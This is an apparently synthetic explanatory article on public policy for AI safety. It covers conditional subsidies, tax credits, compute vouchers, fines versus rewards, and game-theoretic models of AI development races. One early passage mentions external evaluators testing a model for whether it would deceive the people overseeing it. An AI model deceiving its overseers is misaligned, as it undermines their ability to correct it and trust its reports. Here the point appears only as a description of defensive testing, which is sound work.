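# Subsidies, Compute Vouchers and Tax Credits Conditional on AI Safety

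## What a conditional safety subsidy is

A conditional safety subsidy is public money, or something worth money, that an AI developer receives only if it meets a stated safety requirement. A government can provide it through the tax system, cheap computing time or an advantage in bidding for public contracts. The intended recipients are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The argument for paying these companies, even if they aren't short of money, depends on a gap between what safety work is worth to the company that does it and what it is worth to everyone else.

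### An evaluation that mostly helps other people

After training a model, a developer may consider paying an outside organisation for a safety evaluation, which is a structured test of the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or of the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes tests of this kind. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model could plan laboratory work, help with cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it. OpenAI gives such testers early versions of its models, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and has let several of them read a model's written reasoning. It offers them payment or help with the cost of using its models, and neither depends on the result. It then publishes summaries of some findings in the system card, a document that accompanies a release. People in the field call this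 kind of publication disclosure.

The developer gets part of the benefit of testing. Brundage and colleagues mention catching faults before they cause costly incidents and gaining the trust of corporate and government customers. But if a test leads the developer to fix a model that would have helped somebody plan an attack, the people who gain most may never have used the model. Rival developers also gain when they read the findings and copy the fix. The developer bears the fee, the engineers' time and the delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

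An externality is an effect on outsiders that a product's price leaves out. *Externalities*, Helbling's primer for the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as a negative example and research as a positive one, since other people build on research without paying for it. Suppose the evaluation costs the developer $3 million, including the delay, and is worth $2 million to the developer and $4 million to other people. The developer would lose $1 million by going ahead, so it declines, although the total benefit is twice the cost. A payment of slightly more than $1 million, conditional on the evaluation, would reverse the decision. In general, with cost *c*, private benefit *b* and benefit to others *e*, the developer goes ahead unaided when *b* exceeds *c*, while society gains whenever *b* + *e* exceeds *c*. A subsidy can help when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *e*, and it has to cover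 at least *c* − *b*.

The idea of paying for positive externalities goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that governments should tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. By the same logic, Helbling explains, governments should subsidise those who benefit others. Ronald Coase later pointed out that the parties can sometimes settle the matter by private contract, provided that their rights are clear, transaction costs are low and everyone knows the relevant facts. None of these conditions holds for the future victims of an AI-assisted attack, who do not yet know they will be victims. Even paying customers may pay too little for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a company that supplies one model to many competing firms. Its safety training benefits all of them, but the fees it can negotiate return only part of that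 value. The paper does not analyse catastrophic risks, where the developer cannot charge most of the beneficiaries at all.

Whether the externality is positive or negative depends on the baseline chosen. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats safety research as a benefit that developers give the public. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, stress instead that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while society bears the gravest risks. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and the disagreement is more about entitlement than economics. Anyone who believes that developers owe the public a tested model will find it odd to pay them for the testing.

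AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. It is not a government tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values compared with an equivalent system that is not. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) divides the safety tax into the difficulty of implementing a safety technique and the general ability that the model loses.

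The size of the safety tax is still an empirical question, and it varies with the technique. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the trade-off as specific to the methods of training and testing used, and advises against assuming that safety must make a model less useful. Jensen and colleagues allow for a safety tax of zero or below, which could arise if buyers refused to buy unsafe self-driving cars. The developer would then have its own reasons to do the safety work, and the case for paying it to do so would be weak.

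### Four design choices

Anyone who drafts a conditional subsidy must specify the activity whose cost it covers (the paid activity), what the developer must do to qualify (the eligibility condition), who verifies that the developer has done it, and what happens if the developer fails to do so. For the developer above, a simple scheme would refund half of the evaluator's fee if the developer published the report.

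The activity a subsidy pays for may be closely related to the condition for receiving it, or entirely separate. A tax credit for safety research, such as the 25 percent credit in ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), pays for safety work. In a plain-language summary of the 2023 paper *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen contrasts a general change in the price of computing power with a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. That discount depends on safety but pays for computing power, which a developer can use to train a stronger model as easily as to test an existing one. The government therefore helps pay for whatever the audited developer does with the discounted computing power.

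In 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a tax credit for semiconductor production to data centres and steel grid components, a request that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) criticised. If Congress granted such a credit only to companies that passed a safety evaluation, it would be a conditional safety subsidy, even though the money would still go into construction.

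The research credit is the better design in some respects but not all. Under a 25 percent credit, each further dollar of qualifying safety work costs a developer 75 cents, however much it has already done, whereas an audit discount rewards it only for passing. But unless the law added a condition about releases, a developer could run an excellent research programme, collect the credit and release a model that no outsider had tested.

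Conditions also differ in whether they concern conduct or results. A government could pay the developer for commissioning and publishing the evaluation, or only for passing it. Paying only for a pass gives the developer a motive to pick a lenient evaluator and avoid searching hard for problems. OpenAI's rule that no tester's fee depends on the findings would not remove that motive, because the developer's subsidy would still depend on them.

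The right verifier depends on the condition. A tax inspector can confirm from the accounts that a company paid forty researchers, but checking whether a model resists misuse requires people who can test models. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. They also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may come to approve them without proper scrutiny, and they mention insurers, regulator-controlled funds and industry levies as other ways to pay auditors.

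The mildest consequence for a developer that fails the condition is that it gets nothing. That is enough if the verifier finds the failure before payment. If the failure emerges later, the government needs a clawback, a power to recover money the developer has already received. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the proceeds on public safety initiatives. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a scheme modeled on bottle recycling, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest after a set period if its model has caused no safety issues. If the law compels the deposit, the only public money involved is the interest, and the scheme looks more like a refundable tax than a subsidy.

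### The forms that payment takes

A tax deduction lowers a company's taxable income. Companies can generally deduct salaries and other business costs already, so a deduction works as an incentive only if it exceeds what the company spent. Suppose a profitable developer spends $40 million on safety research and the law lets it deduct $60 million. The extra $20 million deduction saves it an extra $4.2 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent.

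A tax credit is subtracted from the tax bill, so a 25 percent credit on the same $40 million is worth $10 million. Even supporters can confuse credits with deductions. In Haykel's illustration of the ARI credit, a developer that spends $40 million may exempt $10 million of its income from tax. That is a deduction, and at a 21 percent tax rate it would save the developer $2.1 million.

An ordinary tax credit is of no immediate use to a company that owes no tax, such as a developer operating at a loss. Haykel suggests that a credit for these developers could be refundable, so that the government pays them in cash whatever part of the credit exceeds the tax they owe, or transferable, so that they could sell it to a company that does owe tax.

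A grant is a direct payment for an agreed piece of work. The agency usually chooses among applicants and can pay before the work is complete, which suits small organisations without cash in hand. Any company that meets the terms can claim a tax credit, but it claims after it has paid for the work.

A compute voucher is a credit that pays for all or part of a user's computing time. Beijing's municipal government allocates 100 million RMB a year in computing subsidies to firms that work on large-scale AI model services, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). To turn such a subsidy into a safety subsidy, a government would have to make firms meet a safety requirement before receiving it.

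A procurement preference gives suppliers that meet a requirement an advantage in winning public contracts. The government may add points to their bids or exclude other suppliers. Because the government receives a product for its money, the subsidy is only the part of the supplier's gain that comes from the preference.

### Prizes, liability protection and mandates

A prize also rewards safety work, but a company can lose it to a competitor, whereas a developer that meets the terms of a tax credit gets the credit whatever its rivals do. Some prizes involve no money. For example, *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a presidential medal for AI safety that perhaps three organisations would receive each year.

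Protection from lawsuits is harder to distinguish from a subsidy, because it can be worth a great deal to a developer. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers receive protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, when customers misuse their models. Like a conditional subsidy, this gives developers a benefit in return for meeting a condition, but the expense falls on injured people who would otherwise have won damages rather than on the public budget.

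A mandate is a legal duty that applies whether or not the company wants public money. ARI (2026) counts three US states that have enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how developers manage severe risks. It now calls for minimum federal standards alongside the state laws. A promise without money or legal force is neither a subsidy nor a mandate. One example is the voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026, reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

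### Two borderline cases

Suppose a health ministry buys AI services only from suppliers with a safety certificate. This is the strongest form of procurement preference, and it counts as a conditional subsidy because a developer that sells nothing to the ministry has no duty to obtain the certificate. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers do not sell to governments, and that Safe Superintelligence does not prioritise releasing products at all. The rule still feels like a mandate to a company that depends on government work. The subsidy is only the extra amount the public pays for certification. If open bidding would have produced a price of $95 million and the restricted contest produces $100 million, the subsidy is $5 million.

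A very large tax break is harder to distinguish from a mandate. Suppose two developers sell similar services at close to cost, and certified developers get a tax break worth a fifth of their costs. If one refuses certification, it cannot match the other's prices and will soon lose its customers. The tax break is still a subsidy because developers are legally free to refuse it, though that freedom means little to a company on thin margins. The legal difference still matters, because the treasury pays for the tax break and a developer whose backers tolerate losses can turn it down and release an untested model without breaking any law. A mandate would constrain that developer too, if it were enforced.

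In the United States, these subsidies for AI safety remain mostly a proposal. Axios reported in March 2025 that ARI was about to press Republicans in Congress to adopt its tax credit, at a time when the party had almost no interest in new AI regulation. In April 2026, Arbel was still arguing for a safety research credit and a tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI. Much of the evidence on how such payments would work therefore has to come from other fields. Arbel bases these proposals on the US tax credit for research on drugs for rare diseases, which dates from 1983, and the tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances and vehicles. A drug credit is tied to a named disease, however, and Arbel concedes that safety research is much harder to tell apart from work that simply makes a model more capable.

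## How a subsidy differs from a tax or a mandate in theory

The argument for paying developers has four premises. The first is that developers bear only part of the harm their models may do, and the second is that they therefore spend too little on safety. The third is that a payment can close the gap between what safety work costs them and what it earns them, and the fourth is that it can do so without slowing them down or driving them abroad. Each premise has met a serious objection, and the fourth is the weakest.

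### The four premises

Developers would bear only a tiny share of the loss from an AI catastrophe, although a scandal can drive away their customers and a catastrophe could kill their own staff. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. At that rate, avoiding such a risk is worth $500 million to a developer's 5,000 employees and $33 trillion to 330 million Americans. No court could make the company pay for harm on that scale afterwards, because the company would run out of money first.

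In support of the second premise, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel point out that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making models more capable as on safety. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since nobody knows what the right one is. Competition can also push companies towards safety. Tsoy finds that competing firms that build products on someone else's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

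That exception seems right. Customers soon notice when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they have no experience of one that helps start an epidemic. The premise that developers underspend on safety is therefore strongest for rare, enormous harms. Jones calculates that most of the scenarios he models would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations were given no weight. A subsidy that also covered work on rude or unreliable chatbots would pay for work the market already rewards.

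The usual objection to the third premise is that frontier developers are already rich. Arbel replies that a credit changes where their next dollar goes, however large their budget. He gives the example of OpenAI, which publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a safety team and later left the team with 1 to 2 percent. A credit is supposed to influence the research director who decides which team gets the next cluster of chips. But if the computing power was worth far more to OpenAI in other uses, a modest credit would not have kept it with the safety team.

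On the fourth premise, Arbel says that tax credits and procurement incentives neither impose compliance costs nor slow development. This is plausible for a credit that pays only for research, but it can't be true of a payment for completing a test before release. The test takes just as long whoever pays for it, so a company that accepts the money has agreed to go more slowly.

The claim that taxes and mandates drive companies abroad has better support. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to move their computing offshore to wherever taxes are lowest. Tsoy adds that strict minimum safety standards reduce profits and might cause a model provider to leave the market. Kay (2025), in *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, shows that clean subsidies are more effective under the same conditions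 that lead a carbon tax to push polluting activity abroad. Kay's optimal policy still includes a tax, and the balance between tax and subsidy depends on how much activity would leave. The case for paying AI developers on these grounds therefore depends on how likely they are to leave, which they have an interest in exaggerating.

### One evaluation programme under three policies

Suppose a programme of safety evaluations costs a developer $20 million, saves it $5 million by catching faults early and spares other people $100 million of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The programme has a net benefit to society of $85 million, but the developer would lose $15 million on it. The government could pay the developer $15 million to run the programme, fine it $15 million for releasing the model without the evaluations, or make the programme compulsory.

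| Policy | Change in the developer's profit if it runs the programme | Change if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$15 million | 0 |
| $15 million payment | 0 | 0 |
| $15 million fine | −$15 million | −$15 million |
| Mandate | −$15 million | Not a legal option |

The payment and the fine each leave the developer indifferent between running the programme and not running it, and a dollar more of either would lead it to run the programme. The mandate has the same result if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, illustrates the equivalence with a smoker. Charging a dollar for smoking a cigarette and paying a dollar for throwing it away both add a dollar to the cost of smoking it, because a smoker who is offered the payment gives it up by smoking.

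Once the developer has run the programme, however, it is $15 million richer under the payment than under the fine or the mandate, and taxpayers are $15 million poorer.

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) shows that a reward and a fine of the same size give a developer the same incentive to comply, even when enforcement is imperfect. Let *x* be the developer's net cost of complying and *p* the probability of an inspection. The inspector mistakenly fails a compliant developer with probability *α* and passes a non-compliant one with probability *β*. To induce compliance, the reward or fine must be at least *x* / [*p*(1 − *α* − *β*)]. If the net cost is $15 million, the chance of inspection is one in two and both error rates are 10 percent, the minimum is $37.5 million.

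Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also give conditions under which the equivalence fails. A fine has more effect than a reward on a company that dislikes risk, because complying removes the risk of a fine but leaves the company unsure of getting a reward. But a fine can't take more than the company owns, so a start-up with $10 million in the bank has little more to fear from a fine of $37.5 million than from one of $10 million.

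### The cost of delay

Suppose the programme also delays the release by four weeks, and each week costs the developer $10 million in profit it will never recover. Taking part now costs the developer $55 million, so it will turn down a payment of $15 million, and it will pay a fine of $15 million rather than take part. The mandate still works if the penalty exceeds $55 million.

Economists call the condition for accepting a voluntary scheme the participation constraint. The payment must cover the developer's cost less its private benefit, as before, plus its loss from delay, so it must be at least *c* − *b* + *d*. Delay is a particular problem for tax credits, because the evaluator's invoice doesn't include its cost. Even a credit for the full $20 million bill would leave this developer $35 million worse off.

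A payment of $55 million could still be worthwhile for society. If nobody else gains from the developer's lost sales, the programme produces $105 million of benefits for $60 million of costs. If rivals pick up some of those sales, the cost to society is lower. But the government can't observe *d* directly, and the developer has an incentive to overstate it. The loss may also be much greater than a few weeks' sales if being first is valuable in itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competition between companies and the harm they leave to others as separate parts of the incentive to race. A payment calculated only from that harm could be far too small to make a leading developer wait.

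### Which companies accept

A uniform payment appeals most to the developers that find the condition easiest to meet. Imagine three developers whose net costs, including delay, are $5 million, $15 million and $55 million. If the government offers each $15 million, the first joins and makes a profit of $10 million, the second breaks even and the third stays out. To attract the third, the government would have to offer all three $55 million. It would then spend $165 million to cover net costs of $75 million.

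Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call the surplus an information rent, because the government pays it only because it doesn't know each company's costs. If it knew them, it could offer each company just enough to cover them. Some of the low-cost companies may even be free riders that would have run the programme without any payment.

A fine of $15 million has the same effect on the three developers, except that the third has to pay it. With greenhouse gases, it makes sense to start by cutting emissions where it costs least, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. AI models differ in how much harm they could do. The developer with the most to lose from waiting may well have the most powerful model, and releasing it untested could matter more than anything the other two do.

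Voluntary sorting is more useful when the government doesn't know what to ask for. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a task that is worth $100 to society and would cost one person $90 and another $110. Only the first should do it. A reward of $100 would attract the first and leave the second alone, whereas a fine of $100 would punish the second for not doing a task that would cost more than it is worth. In an earlier article, *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, they name this "specification problem" as one of two situations in which rewards can be superior.

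Much safety research fits that description. Arbel admits that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, so no legislature can order companies to install one. The argument is much weaker for a standard evaluation whose steps a regulator could write down.

### The cost of public funds

Raising $15 million for the payment costs the economy more than $15 million, because most taxes discourage some work or investment. Economists often assume an extra cost of 30 cents per dollar raised, or 50 cents if they are pessimistic. At 30 cents, the $55 million payment in the delay example costs an extra $16.5 million, which reduces the net benefit from $45 million to $28.5 million. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) notes that the same reasoning applies to tax credits, since the government has to do without the revenue or find it elsewhere.

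The extra cost depends on which kind of tax is used. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (2025) distinguishes lump-sum taxes from those that distort people's choices, and notes that governments sometimes introduce the second kind to reduce a problem, as with a tax on greenhouse gas emissions. Faivre and Cen similarly suggest that a tax on the AI sector could both discourage harm and pay for oversight.

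Fines also have a budgetary advantage apart from the revenue they raise. If every developer complies, a government that uses fines pays them nothing, while one that uses rewards has to pay them all. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call this the multiplication effect. The government can reuse the same threat as long as people obey, but it can spend each reward only once.

Subsidies can still be a good use of money. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 tax and spending policies by the benefit each produced per dollar of net cost to the government. Subsidies for producing clean energy, such as the tax credit for wind power, did better than every other kind of subsidy in the sample, including those for electric vehicles. The calculation includes the gains to others when producers learn by doing. A safety subsidy could have a similar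 benefit if evaluators become faster and cheaper with practice. Fuel taxes and cap-and-trade schemes were highly efficient ways of raising revenue.

### Why the equivalence fails in the long run

The example so far has a fixed number of developers. Over several years, higher profits attract new companies and lower profits drive some out, so a payment and a fine that lead to the same choice today can produce industries of different sizes. William Baumol and Wallace Oates made this point about pollution in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, warning that a subsidy may reduce each firm's emissions but still raise the industry's total above what it would have been with no policy.

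Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* explains how this happens in the simplest case, where every unit of output causes the same pollution and firms initially break even. The government offers to pay firms for each tonne they cut. They reduce their output to collect the money and now make a profit, which attracts new firms until the profit is gone. By then the product's price is lower than before the subsidy, so customers buy more of it and total pollution is higher.

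This outcome isn't inevitable. Kohn describes simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which emissions fall, either because smaller firms pollute less per unit of output or because the new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers. In Kohn's own model, firms can also install equipment that cleans up production. AI has scarce inputs too, notably expert researchers and advanced chips, and a subsidy for evaluations would let few additional organisations afford to train a frontier model. A payment that exactly covers a developer's net cost gives nobody a new reason to enter, so the danger comes from the information rents paid on top of that cost.

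How much entry matters depends on how much risk the condition removes. Suppose four developers each impose $140 million of expected harm on others, $560 million in total. If the evaluation programme removes $100 million of harm per developer, the total falls to $160 million, and it would take ten more developers to bring it back to $560 million. If a weaker programme removes only $20 million per developer, the total falls to $480 million, and a single entrant raises it to $600 million.

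A subsidy can also help existing companies expand. Driesen and Popp describe a Mexican programme that subsidised new refrigerators and air conditioners. Replacing refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8 percent, but replacing air conditioners increased it, because households ran the cheaper machines more often. An AI developer could likewise use the money it saves on testing to train its next model sooner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving each company more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the model, whether the arrival itself also becomes more dangerous depends on the number of competitors.

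One remedy is to combine the subsidy with a tax on output, which Fullerton and Mohr (2002) apply to toxic waste in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*. A subsidy for legal disposal persuades some firms to stop dumping waste illegally, but it also makes waste cheaper to produce, so firms produce more of it. They find that adding a tax on the firms' products more than triples the welfare gain from the subsidy alone. The equivalent for AI would be to subsidise evaluations and tax sales of AI services. The tax would hold back expansion and help to pay for the subsidy, but it would also restore the incentive to move abroad, and avoiding that incentive was one reason to prefer a subsidy.

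### The objection to paying polluters

Many people will object to such payments even if the economics is sound. In their chapter *Taxes versus subsidies*, Baumol and Oates compare a polluter that asks for public money to a robber who asks his victims to finance his "going straight". They concede that the polluter sometimes has a case, as when a company builds a smoky factory far from any town and a town later grows up around it. Frontier developers can hardly make that argument, because the people their models endanger were there before the models.

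Galle's more practical worry is that companies that expect the government to pay them for behaving well gain by behaving badly until it does. A developer that was about to set up an evaluation programme might do better to wait for the tax credit. Many environmental scholars defend subsidies as the best politically feasible option. Galle replies that giving in to demands for payment, like giving in to blackmail, encourages worse behaviour in future.

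*The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) accepts political compromise more readily than Galle does. It argues that if the better of two programmes would require a long and expensive campaign to enact, and the other is only slightly worse and would pass easily, purely economic considerations may favour the second. The paper treats the legislature's attitude as a given, like the cost of steel. Galle objects that subsidies help to shape that attitude. The two positions differ over how paying a subsidy now affects later bargaining, and the answer probably depends on whether companies expect the payments to continue.

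A better reply to the objection is that safety research produces knowledge that others can use. Arbel gives the example of Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors copy it. Fining AI companies for the harm their own models cause would not encourage them to share a breakthrough like that, because a developer would still gain nothing from making its rivals' models safer. Driesen and Popp similarly argue that even with a price on carbon, markets do not necessarily provide enough incentive to innovate in clean technology.

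Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite the economist Donald Wittman's rule of thumb that governments should use rewards for positive externalities and penalties for negative ones. Galle thinks there is a surprisingly good, though less clear-cut, case for using penalties even for positive externalities. On either view, the reply about knowledge justifies paying only for what other people can use. Suppose that $40 million of the $100 million benefit in the example came from rivals copying the developer's fixes. The public would have a good reason to contribute towards that part if the developer published the fixes. The other $60 million is the value of preventing harm by the developer's own model, and the comparison with the robber still applies to that part.

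## What models of AI races say about safety subsidies

A payment that persuades one developer to do more safety work may also change what its rivals do. Game theorists study these reactions with models in which each developer does whatever is best for it given the others' choices. The result is a Nash equilibrium if no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. The numbers in these models come from assumptions, not from measurements of how real developers respond to public money, so the models are mainly useful for showing what the effect of a subsidy depends on.

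In an example from Jensen's *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two developers can each act safely or take a risk that triples their own payoff but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both act safely, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. Taking the risk gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other developer does, so both take it, although both would be better off if neither did.

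A grant with no conditions would add the same amount to every outcome, so it would not change either developer's choice. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 for acting safely would make safety the better choice for a developer whatever its rival did. A payment of 0.4 would lead only one of the two developers to act safely. A developer whose rival takes the risk would get 0.9 by acting safely and 0.75 by taking the risk, so it would choose safety. A developer whose rival is safe would still take the risk, because that would give it 1.5 rather than 1.4.

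### Dividing computing power between safety and performance

Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much safety to buy. Each developer pays a price *r* per unit of computing power, spends *x* units on performance and *y* units on safety, and gets

*p* = *Bx*ᵝ and *s* = *Ay*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ.

Here *p* is the performance of the developer's system and *s* is the odds that the system does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how well each kind scales with computing power. The exponent *θ* represents the safety tax. When it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

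A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of total performance. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize for all of them, and *σ* is the probability that none of them does. If the prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs the developer *d*, its expected payoff is

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

Safety work raises *σ*, which helps every developer, while performance work raises one developer's *q* at the expense of the others. Developers therefore do less safety work than they would choose as a group, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

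If a government makes computing power cheaper for two identical developers, safety falls when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and rises when *θ* is smaller. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition.) To see why, suppose each developer responds by using four times as much computing power for both purposes, which multiplies *s* by 4 to the power *α* − *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, that chance rises to 93 percent when *θ* is 0.5 and falls to 86 percent when *θ* is 1.5. In the second case, the chance that both avoid disaster falls from 81 to 75 percent. Real developers would also change how they divide the computing power, but the paper's numerical solutions follow the same rule.

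Jensen and colleagues don't estimate *θ*, and they note that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does. Because *θ* is unknown, it is uncertain whether a compute subsidy with no safety condition would improve safety.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government could also offer cheap computing power to only one developer. If the discount is large enough, the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 1, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. But unless *θ* is low, safety gets worse as the price starts to fall and improves only when the discount is very large.

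This result is only weak support for creating a monopoly. It requires a prize of fixed size, and Jensen and colleagues say that it would not strictly hold if developers valued powerful AI for its own sake. Their model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, so it leaves out the new competitors that a subsidy may attract.

The choice of recipient matters more when the subsidy is modest. Jensen and colleagues consider a leader that is twice as productive at performance work as its rival, and a subsidy that halves the recipient's price. When *θ* is fairly high, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the laggard, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the developer most likely to win. When *θ* is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the laggard, which would otherwise neglect safety to keep up. At the highest values of *θ* in their example,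 it is safest to subsidise nobody.

A government can sometimes reduce risk more by funding the less cautious developer. Suppose two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a subsidy lets the more cautious one raise its chance to 95 percent. If the other falls behind and cuts corners until its chance is 80 percent, the chance that both avoid disaster drops from 81 to 76 percent. If the less cautious developer had received the money instead, it would have been under less pressure to take risks, and the cautious one would have sacrificed less safety to catch up than its rival did.

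How often this happens depends on what caution means. Jensen and colleagues mostly treat it as a belief that safety is expensive, which in the model is a low estimate of *A*. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is better when its rival thinks safety is almost free. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the rival can be better. If caution instead means fearing a disaster more, the results are even less clear. In one example, where one developer's *d* is twice the other's, subsidising the less fearful developer is safer at every value of *θ* shown. But if safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the more fearful developer is safer when *θ* is high.

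Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for a finite set of parameter values and kept the statements that held every time, so these results have no formal proofs. The warning about the cautious developer still seems hard to dismiss, because it depends only on a rival taking more risk when it falls behind. A government that gave computing time to whichever developer had the best safety record would be relying on the rival not to respond this way.

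### Paying for the level of safety reached

A follow-up by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three alternatives to a general compute subsidy. A government could discount only the inputs to safety research. It could subsidise all of a developer's spending if an auditor certified that the developer's plans met a safety threshold. Or it could pay nothing and penalise developers that missed the threshold. Roughly speaking, all three promote safety better than a subsidy that developers can spend as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can produce significantly more safety than the safety-only discount and cost significantly less.

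Halving the price of safety inputs has the same effect as multiplying *A* by 2 to the power *α*. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, raising *A* for two identical developers makes them safer, but they also spend more on performance. Some of the public money spent on a safety-only discount therefore speeds up the race. If *θ* is positive, the extra performance also makes safety harder to achieve.

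A certification threshold gives the developer a stronger reason to reach a particular level of safety work than a discount does, because a developer that falls just short loses the whole subsidy, including the part that would have paid for its performance work. With a discount, doing slightly less safety work reduces the subsidy only slightly.

The auditor must certify the level of safety that the developer will reach after it receives the money. If the auditor instead certified the developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and a *θ* of 1.5 on its present record, that developer could use the subsidy to quadruple its computing power for both safety and performance. Its chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 86 percent, but it would still hold a certificate for 90 percent. If the auditor certified the final level, the developer could quadruple its computing power for performance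 only if it also multiplied its computing power for safety by eight, which would keep its chance at 90 percent.

The same rule also reduces the danger from rivals, because any developer that meets the threshold can get the subsidy, which gives them a reason to meet it too. If a government instead selects the safest developer in advance, the others have no way to earn the subsidy and may respond recklessly. Even under the open rule, a rival that refuses to meet the threshold will face a subsidised competitor and may cut corners, as discussed earlier.

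Penalties can benefit the developers themselves. In the two-developer example, a fine of slightly more than 0.5 for taking the risk would lead both to act safely. Neither would pay the fine, and each would get 1 instead of 0.75. Jensen and his co-authors suggest that developers may prefer severe penalties if nothing milder would stop their competitors from defecting.

A condition that requires disclosure can also speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the developer warns the people who defend against attacks, it also gives a competitor a clue about its progress, and the competitor may make its next investment sooner. When the competitor responds to some warnings and not others, a larger reporting subsidy produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up the competitor.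 Ding finds that a positive but capped subsidy minimises accident risk only if the developer itself has little to lose from an accident.

### Rewards and punishments in an evolutionary race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of model. Developers have two strategies, always following safety precautions or always ignoring them, and over time they tend to copy whichever has been more successful instead of calculating an equilibrium. Precautions cost money and slow development. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed *v*, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

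The main case is a short race for a prize much larger than the profits made along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones, so developers as a group do better with safety only if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*v*. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, whereas a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. As a result, safe behaviour spreads without help only if the probability of disaster exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the probability is between them, developers race unsafely even though safety would be better for them all.

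Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Safe developers can also reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the developer that does it.

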